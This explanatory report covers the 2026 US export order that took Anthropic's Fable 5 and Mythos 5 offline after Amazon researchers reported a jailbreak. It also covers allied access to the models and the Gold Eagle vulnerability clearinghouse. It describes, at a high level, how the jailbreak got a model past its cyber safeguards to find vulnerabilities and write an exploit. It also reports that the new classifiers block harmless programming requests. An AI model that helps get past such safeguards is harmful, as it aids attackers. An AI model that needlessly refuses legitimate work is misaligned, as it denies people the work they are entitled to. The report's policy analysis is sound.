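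The guidance is less useful to the organisations that agents attack. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that it leaves them dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified, because the agencies wrote mainly for those who train and test agents, while Hugging Face had to investigate an attacker it couldn't identify, using tools that refused to help. CISA has since issued separate advice for defenders, which *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December. Faster containment would limit the damage from such an attack, but only the laboratory running the agents can tell the victim where they came from.

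## The June 2026 order that cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign citizens from using them. Officials imposed the controls, which lasted 18 days, after hearing of a jailbreak. They made no exception for the allies whose security agencies sign joint guidance with the NSA.

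### Who could use Mythos before the order

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The aim was to let these organisations repair their products before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

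Nearly all the early users were American. UK AISI, which tested Mythos in April, was for some weeks the only known user outside the United States, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Foreign banks, regulators and governments lobbied for access, or at least for a briefing on what Anthropic had found. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, may run much of the same software as JPMorganChase, but it couldn't search that software with Mythos and had to wait for the makers to release fixes.

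The European Union tried for weeks to obtain access to Mythos. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered its own model in the meantime. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would use its new legal powers from August to obtain Mythos if necessary.

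On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company wouldn't name the organisations or the countries, so the best list comes from the Financial Times' sources. It includes the remaining Five Eyes countries (Canada, Australia and New Zealand), eight European countries, India, Japan and South Korea. The new members included Samsung, the payments network Swift, the securities firm Euroclear and NATO. The newspaper's sources also listed ENISA, but according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Anthropic had only offered access, and officials were discussing how to make it secure.

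The US government had a say in which foreign organisations became members. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news outlets suggested it was SK Telecom, which denies any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

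According to the Post, the additions damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the new models came out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a related fear that an organisation linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Some officials therefore already wanted to restrict the model when the jailbreak came to light.

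### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

| Date and time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
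| Friday 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all users |
| Friday 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

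Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and the company promptly told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. It is less clear how the finding reached the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials urged him to tell Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

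The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding. The NSA said Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday's events. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and one called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The source at Anthropic says the 1 p.m. call included no details about the threat. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and each side had reason to blame the other. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version under his own name. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the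 flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

### An "is informed" letter

American companies normally work out from published rules whether they need a licence to export something. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and nobody else has to see the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

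Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter to Anthropic relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department require a licence when goods might be diverted to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the risk of such diversion as the reason for the order.

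The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every destination and every foreign national, wherever they were. The order also applied inside the United States under the "deemed export" doctrine, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it. If a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office used Mythos 5, the company would have been exporting without a licence. The same applied if a British government tester or an Australian bank's security team used it. The order had no exemption for allies, including members of the Five Eyes.

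Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. An account with a billing address in Ohio, for example, may belong to a foreign student. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everyone, and announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Mayer Brown's lawyers found the order unusual. It appeared to control the model itself, whereas earlier rules had covered only a model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The lawyers accepted that fears about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis,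 but they knew of no precedent for a worldwide rule on those grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

Lutnick's letter did not mention the older Mythos Preview, and some Glasswing members kept using it, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. But ENISA, the European agency still negotiating for Mythos Preview, learned that its promised access was no longer possible. The order therefore harmed ENISA more than some American companies that already had the model.

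### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same task. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. UK AISI, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

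Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the researchers had made the model do ordinary defensive work. She might be biased, since Anthropic chose her and she sells services in this field, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her view is also consistent with the tests on other models, which any laboratory could repeat.

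The government has published much less. Officials told Cai and Haslett that the NSA's review gave them "proof", but they haven't released it. One official did give Axios a coherent reason for treating Fable 5 differently. The official argued that no other model reached the level of Mythos, so only Fable 5's safeguards were protecting the public from a new kind of danger. By this argument, the harmless results Amazon obtained matter less than what someone might obtain next. Anthropic weakened its position somewhat by saying that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

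Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a weakness. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its findings.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about what Amazon had found. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA had found something worse. Officials may also have been less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with another company because they were worried about the South Korean firm and Chinese access.

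### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers, the filters that screen conversations, to block some requests that are probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers is still likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic says the reported jailbreak got no further than this margin.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails". CAISI tested the new safeguards, but the number of legitimate requests they now block is not public.

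The department lifted the order in two steps. Its letter of 26 June let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the text). A French engineer at a New York bank on the list could therefore use the model, but the French government's cyber defenders could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

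The withdrawal came after Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks proactively, among other things, according to a letter from Lutnick that DW describes. Anthropic also made several public commitments to share information with the US government:

- It will give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers working beside the testers.
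- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will show them its reports on attackers before publication.
- It will join the clearinghouse for software flaws under Executive Order 14409.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

These promises go well beyond what CISA asks for in its voluntary playbook, but none of them is to an allied government. If Anthropic discovers a serious jailbreak, British or Australian officials may have to rely on the US government to pass on the warning, as they often do with reports under the 2015 Act.

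Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. It has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. The NSA, which thought someone could remove the safeguards, might have scored it high on both. If the scale had existed in June, both sides would have seen what they disagreed about and could have tested it, though this would not have settled the dispute.

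### How allies and security researchers reacted

Politicians and other prominent people in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a wake-up call. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that some now described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure that their countries needed to control better. Mathilde Velliet of the French Institute for Foreign Relations said in The Edge Singapore that the ban "materialises a risk that had been on everyone's mind" outside the United States. Others proposed using more suppliers and working more closely with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

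G7 leaders met in France the following week, where governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between countries inside it and those outside. It also argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone needs in a crisis. UK AISI, for example, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the order treated its British staff like any other foreigners.

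American security experts also objected. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fortune (2026) lists the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA, among the signatories. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good" (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*), and that the order left a similar OpenAI product alone. Most of them hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of how serious this jailbreak was.

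Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of a frontier model, but wanted Congress to set clear rules for doing so. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

### What access allies have had since

Withdrawing the order did not immediately give allies the access Anthropic had offered them in early June. On 1 July, the European Commission said that ENISA's invitation had not yet led to access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. UK AISI, however, was testing Mythos 5 in July.

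In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5's abilities available to more defenders through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). ENISA had the model by 10 September, about three months after the offer. The Commission confirmed that day that the agency was testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The order explains only part of the delay, since the two sides hadn't agreed on terms before it was issued.

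By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. An insider told Techzine that UK AISI didn't have it either. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a European plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Such a platform would address a company's security concerns, but it couldn't provide access to a model under an American export ban.

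On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Britain's position has also improved. In December, UK AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. But permission to test a model isn't permission to use it to look for flaws in a country's power stations and hospitals. Anthropic doesn't publish a list of members, so outsiders can't tell which allied agencies may use it that way.

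### Did the fast report work?

In one respect, the system worked quickly. Amazon found a weakness within two days of the release and told Anthropic and the government. About two and a half weeks later, Anthropic had a new classifier, CAISI had tested it, and the government had a promise of prompt warnings in future. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI about a more dangerous jailbreak had no such visible result.

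Officials can also argue that private disclosure had failed. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first, and according to Sacks, Anthropic didn't think it was worth fixing until the government insisted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or paused access.

But a developer may reasonably leave a minor flaw alone, just as a software vendor may decide that a bug isn't a security problem. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government forced a repair that only blocked help attackers could easily get elsewhere. Defenders in the United States and abroad lost a tool for finding flaws, and programmers got a model that refuses more harmless requests. The government could have asked for the same repair and promises while the model stayed online.

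### Or did it teach companies to report less?

The order gives developers a new reason not to share flaws they find in their own models. In the invented example of the four AI companies, sharing a weakness costs a company $3 million, and the warnings it gets from the other three are worth $6 million. Suppose sharing also carries a 2% chance that the government hears of the weakness and orders a shutdown costing $200 million. That adds $4 million to the expected cost, bringing it to $7 million. This is more than the warnings are worth, so even a club that shares only with contributors is no longer worthwhile.

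Kessler may have strengthened this fear by telling Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. A company could take that as a reason to cooperate before a release and say as little as possible afterwards.

A company that finds a flaw in someone else's model loses nothing directly if officials shut the model down, and a competitor may even gain. The order could therefore lead companies to report fewer flaws in their own models and more in their rivals'. Amazon doesn't look like a hostile rival, since it is one of Anthropic's largest investors. But it has declined to discuss the report publicly, and one of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched". Other companies may hesitate to report a flaw in a partner's product if doing so is likely to get it banned.

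There is no direct evidence yet that companies report less. Anthropic has promised to report more, and soon after the order it opened a public channel for cyber jailbreaks. But it did both under pressure, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a company would do when nobody is watching. The lesson also depends on whether the report caused the order. If the NSA would have obtained export controls anyway because of the South Korean firm, companies have less reason to blame Amazon's phone call and more reason to be careful about their foreign customers.

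Some of the missing evidence is in Anthropic's records. The company keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, so on 12 June it still had all of them and could have searched for anyone besides Amazon who had used the technique. If hackers had used it to prepare attacks that other models couldn't help with, the fast report probably prevented harm. If nobody had done so, or if the hackers had learned nothing new, the shutdown achieved little. A short summary of the NSA's review, scored on the four proposed criteria, would also help.

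The time companies take to report a flaw after finding it would help show whether they have become quieter, especially at companies that have made no promise like Anthropic's. Counting reports would be a poor test, because Anthropic's promise could raise the total while other developers hide more. CAISI or UK AISI could also test several developers' models independently, then ask each developer in confidence which of the flaws it already knew about. If the share that developers knew about but hadn't reported has grown since June 2026, the order has made them more secretive.

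## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. It collects reports from companies and agencies, checks them, and is supposed to get the most dangerous flaws to the people who can repair them. Anthropic promised to join it when the Commerce Department withdrew its controls.

### More flaws than repairs

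More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than 300 a day and over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed.

Fixes have not kept up with reports of new flaws. Anthropic keeps a public list of the flaws its models find in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% therefore had a recorded fix. In July, Katie Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that there had been 97 fixes for nearly 1,600 valid reports. If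 the two counts are comparable, maintainers fixed about 120 flaws in four months while Anthropic sent them almost 3,500 new ones. At that pace, the November backlog alone would take more than 13 years to clear.

The ledger probably undercounts the fixes. Moussouris complained that Anthropic didn't keep it current, and many of the reports were only weeks or months old. But even if five times as many flaws had been fixed as it lists, nearly four in five would still be unfixed.

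A hypothetical volunteer has 20 hours a month to work on a free program and receives 30 reports of flaws. Checking each report takes half an hour, and fixing a flaw takes two and a half hours. Checking all 30 takes 15 hours, which leaves time for two fixes. If one of the 30 flaws is one attackers will use, and the volunteer picks two at random, the chance of fixing it that month is 7%. If someone else had already checked the reports and put the worst first, the volunteer could have fixed eight flaws, starting with the dangerous one.

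The volunteer also has less time now. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after the attacks they were meant to stop.

### What the order created

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm flaws, keep participants from scanning the same software twice, and coordinate repairs and the delivery of patches. Another part of section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

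The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in reports. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

The Treasury is an unusual agency to run a software programme. Cybersecurity Dive suggests it was chosen partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris told the publication that researchers and vendors trust CERT/CC and CISA after decades of working with them, while the Treasury has no such relationships. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wants the government to restaff CISA, which Congress had already given this job.

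It is still unclear who runs Gold Eagle from day to day. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted in July that the administration had not named an agency to run daily operations. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* described the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. In practice, CISA and Carnegie Mellon University appear to handle the reports. That makes the Treasury's inexperience less of a problem, but it adds to the work of CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff.

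### From report to patch

Gold Eagle is the name of both the clearinghouse and the software that sorts its reports. CISA announced the software on 14 August. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as an extra channel that does the first sorting of reports and reduces duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE. People still submit ordinary reports directly to VINCE.

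CERT/CC developed VINCE, the web platform for coordinating disclosure, in 2020. On 17 September 2026, CISA started taking reports through a new version, VINCE-NT. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA now hosts and manages the platform, which Carnegie Mellon used to host. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) adds that CISA planned to transfer active cases over the following weeks and leave inactive ones on the old platform. Poireault doesn't mention Gold Eagle, so it is unclear whether Gold Eagle's reports still go to CERT/CC's analysts first, as Carnegie Mellon described in August.

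Suppose the faulty size check from the image program is in a free library that 40 programs use to open pictures. On the same Monday, a bank and a power company find it with AI models. The bank tells Gold Eagle that a certain file crashes its cheque scanner, while the power company reports a missing check on line 212 of the library's source code to Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle first has to confirm that the flaw is real. Someone opens the bank's file in an isolated copy of the scanner and sees the program write to memory it should not access. The power company sent no file, so analysts or an AI model have to build one from the company's description.

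The analysts then check for duplicates. The two reports look nothing alike, since one concerns a cheque scanner and the other a line of code. A good way for the analysts to test for a match is to repair line 212 in a trial copy and open the bank's file again. If the crash is gone, the reports probably describe the same flaw. If the analysts miss the match, the library's maintainer investigates the flaw twice, and the flaw may get two CVE numbers. A false match is worse, because a real flaw then drops out of the queue. The public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't explain how it matches reports.

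The flaw then needs a rank, which should be high because 40 programs contain it and an attacker could send the file by email. CISA already directs federal agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk, and it was to stop publishing its weekly list of new flaws on 28 September, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026). Moussouris objects that at least two of the directive's four criteria depend on the organisation, so no central body can produce one ranking that is right for both a hospital and a bank. This is a good argument about installing patches, but it has less force when a maintainer is deciding which patch to write first, because one patch to the library serves everybody.

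Once the case is open in VINCE, a coordinator brings in the maintainer, both finders and the makers of the 40 programs. A White House official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would help with the fixes. They might write the new size check for the volunteer, who would still need to review it. The flaw in the library gets one CVE number, and everyone tries to publish on the same day. Gold Eagle then has to reach the hospitals and utilities that use the programs. Some industrial machines can't be patched, so their operators need other advice, such as to block image files from outside.

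On Wednesday, a student in Berlin finds the same flaw and emails the maintainer. Gold Eagle never sees the email, so it can't catch the duplicate. Moussouris expects researchers everywhere to keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, also doubts that finders will go to the clearinghouse first, but thinks they will use it when a flaw needs national coordination. Gold Eagle can therefore save its participants and federal agencies some repeated scanning, but it can't prevent duplicate reports from people who bypass it.

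### Results, participants and open questions

The White House published no figures when it launched Gold Eagle, and no later count of reports, duplicates or repairs appears to be public. Moussouris urged the government to measure repair rates and times before going further, "or nobody will know if it helped." Without a baseline, officials could call any number of fixes a success.

The launch announcement mentions open-source partners and American infrastructure companies among the participants but names none. Anthropic is the only developer known to have promised to join. The White House official said that participants would use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws.

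Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions companies still needed answered two weeks after the launch, including how the programme chooses software to test, how long participants keep findings to themselves, and whether a software maker may tell its own customers about a flaw. It was also unclear whether anyone promises to write or install a patch. In the case of the image library, if participants hear about the flaw two weeks before everyone else, a bank that joined can protect itself while a credit union that didn't is still exposed. But if Gold Eagle told every credit union, the news would soon reach attackers.

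A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws could also expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, according to *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). The White House official said that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act, which will lapse on 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

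Experts disagree about how useful the government's checking is. Lorenc considers the worry about false reports a bit outdated, because organisations have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. Moussouris replies that people still do most of the checking and fixing, even at Anthropic. They may be describing different kinds of organisations reporting flaws, since a large bank with Mythos and a security team can check its own findings, but a water company with a cheap model probably can't.

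Gold Eagle may not have enough staff if people must do the checking. Moussouris said in August that CERT/CC lacked the money for analysts to handle a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months. CISA's capacity is uncertain too. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its tracking of software flaws, planned to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

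The strongest argument for Gold Eagle is that it could help small organisations. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO that sharing could help local governments that lack the resources to identify new flaws themselves. The government may also know which flaws foreign hackers want, and volunteer maintainers have no way of finding that out.

### Industry schemes and Europe's compulsory reports

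Three industry schemes that overlap and compete with Gold Eagle began in roughly the month before it launched.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Main work | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | Checks, matches and ranks flaws found with AI | No |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | Coordinates disclosure | No |
| Athena | Chainguard | Organises findings | No |
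| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | National response teams and ENISA | Collects reports of flaws that attackers are using | Yes, for makers of products sold in the EU |

Akrites, which was due to go live in September, may be better placed than the Treasury to help with the image library, because the Linux Foundation works with open-source maintainers every day. Athena could help a company organise thousands of findings. Neither has Gold Eagle's access to what the government knows about attackers. The library's flaw could easily end up in all three systems, which would create the duplicates they are supposed to remove. Lorenc says the organisers hope to work together and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

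Stamos sees no need for the government's scheme because the private sector is "doing a great job". Anthropic's ledger suggests that it isn't, at least at repairing flaws. But Gold Eagle hasn't yet shown that it can do better, and more money for maintainers might achieve more than another place to send reports. Moussouris favours such funding, along with laws that make commercial vendors liable for flaws. All three critics have a business interest here. Stamos and Moussouris work for security firms, and Lorenc's company runs Athena.

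The European Union has made some reporting compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, including American companies, to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the law's other requirements start in December 2027.

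When the bank and the power company find the flaw in the image library on Monday, nobody has to tell the EU, because no attacker is using it. If an attack begins on Friday and the maker of the cheque scanner learns of it that afternoon, the maker has until Saturday afternoon to warn the EU. The volunteer who offers the library for free would generally not have this duty.

The European rule is mandatory, so a software maker can't keep quiet and still benefit from others' reports. It also covers far fewer flaws. If attackers exploit 1.4% of the 100,000 recorded in 2026, the EU would receive reports on at most about 1,400. Those reports would be urgent and easier to manage, but they would come only after attacks had begun. Gold Eagle tries to act earlier, but it has a much larger queue and can't make anyone join or fix anything.

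### Whether allies receive the findings

There is no public evidence that allied governments receive Gold Eagle's findings before publication. The order names only American agencies, the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The launch announcement promises information to defenders in the federal government and the private sector and doesn't mention allies either.

One day after the launch, CISA and the NSA published their disclosure guidance with British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts. Inside Privacy (2026) treats the two events as part of the same emphasis on coordination. But the guidance advises companies on how to receive reports from researchers, and doesn't give the three foreign governments access to the clearinghouse.

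Allies can still benefit indirectly. If a German company makes one of the 40 programs that use the image library, a coordinator could invite it into the VINCE case. CISA could also alert the foreign cyber defence organisations it already works with. Everyone eventually gets the patch, but a German agency may miss the early warning that would let it find out which hospitals use the library and prepare them for the update. The US government could give allies that warning without opening the whole database, by telling them about a flaw once the patch has a release date.

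### A target for thieves

Gold Eagle holds descriptions of unfixed software flaws. Moussouris asks, "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" Thieves would get a list of flaws that experts had already checked and ranked, possibly with working demonstrations attached.

The number of unfixed flaws Gold Eagle holds depends on how many arrive each day and how long each one stays. If it took in 50 real flaws a day and each took 40 days to fix, it would hold about 2,000 at any time. Cutting the repair time to 10 days would reduce that to 500. A shortage of analysts therefore slows the clearinghouse and also makes it more dangerous, because more unfixed flaws accumulate there.

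Officials have partly answered this objection. According to The Record, the White House official said at the launch that administrators were building a way to share information about flaws with those who need it, without leaks. CISA says VINCE-NT protects sensitive data while the parties work together. Neither the White House nor CISA has published enough detail for outsiders to judge these protections. CISA's record is also a concern because, as Moussouris points out, the agency left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

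A single break-in at Gold Eagle would expose many vendors at once. Hackers with a good model can find many of the same flaws, but a stolen list would save them the work of finding and checking them. Similar pools already exist, since large vendors keep lists of their own unfixed flaws and Anthropic must hold details of the thousands it has reported. Gold Eagle could limit the loss by storing demonstrations of the flaws separately from the descriptions and deleting the demonstrations once the flaws are fixed.

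### A temptation for the NSA

The NSA helps shape the clearinghouse and also spies on foreign governments, which may use the software covered in the clearinghouse's reports. Section 2(d) of the order doesn't limit how the government uses reports of flaws or bar the NSA's intelligence staff from reading them, although Section 3 provides for limits on how the government uses the AI models that companies submit.

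US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Under a charter the government published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it to a board of officials from several agencies. The board weighs how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw against the flaw's value for intelligence, police or military work. If the board decides to keep a flaw, it must reconsider the decision after a year, and the government must report annually on the process, according to The Washington Times (2017).

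The number of flaws the NSA keeps is secret. An academic estimated from interviews, public documents and budget information that it was probably only dozens (Fortune, 2016). But even one leaked flaw can do great harm. Criminals built WannaCry using Microsoft flaws that the NSA had kept secret. In 2017 it disabled computers in more than 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

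The charter has exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. For example, if a British agency tells the NSA about a flaw in a phone on condition that it stays secret, the NSA may not be allowed to put disclosure to a vote. Instead, the NSA keeps its own record of the flaw and informs the board's chair. The detailed rules are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws bypass the board this way.

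Neither the order nor the launch announcement says whether the process covers reports sent to Gold Eagle. The omission matters little for the bank's report about the image library, because the bank can tell the maintainer itself and the government couldn't keep the flaw secret for long. But the order also directs the clearinghouse to discover flaws. If a government engineer uses Mythos to find one that no company knows about, someone must decide whether to disclose it or keep it secret, which is the kind of decision the board was created to make.

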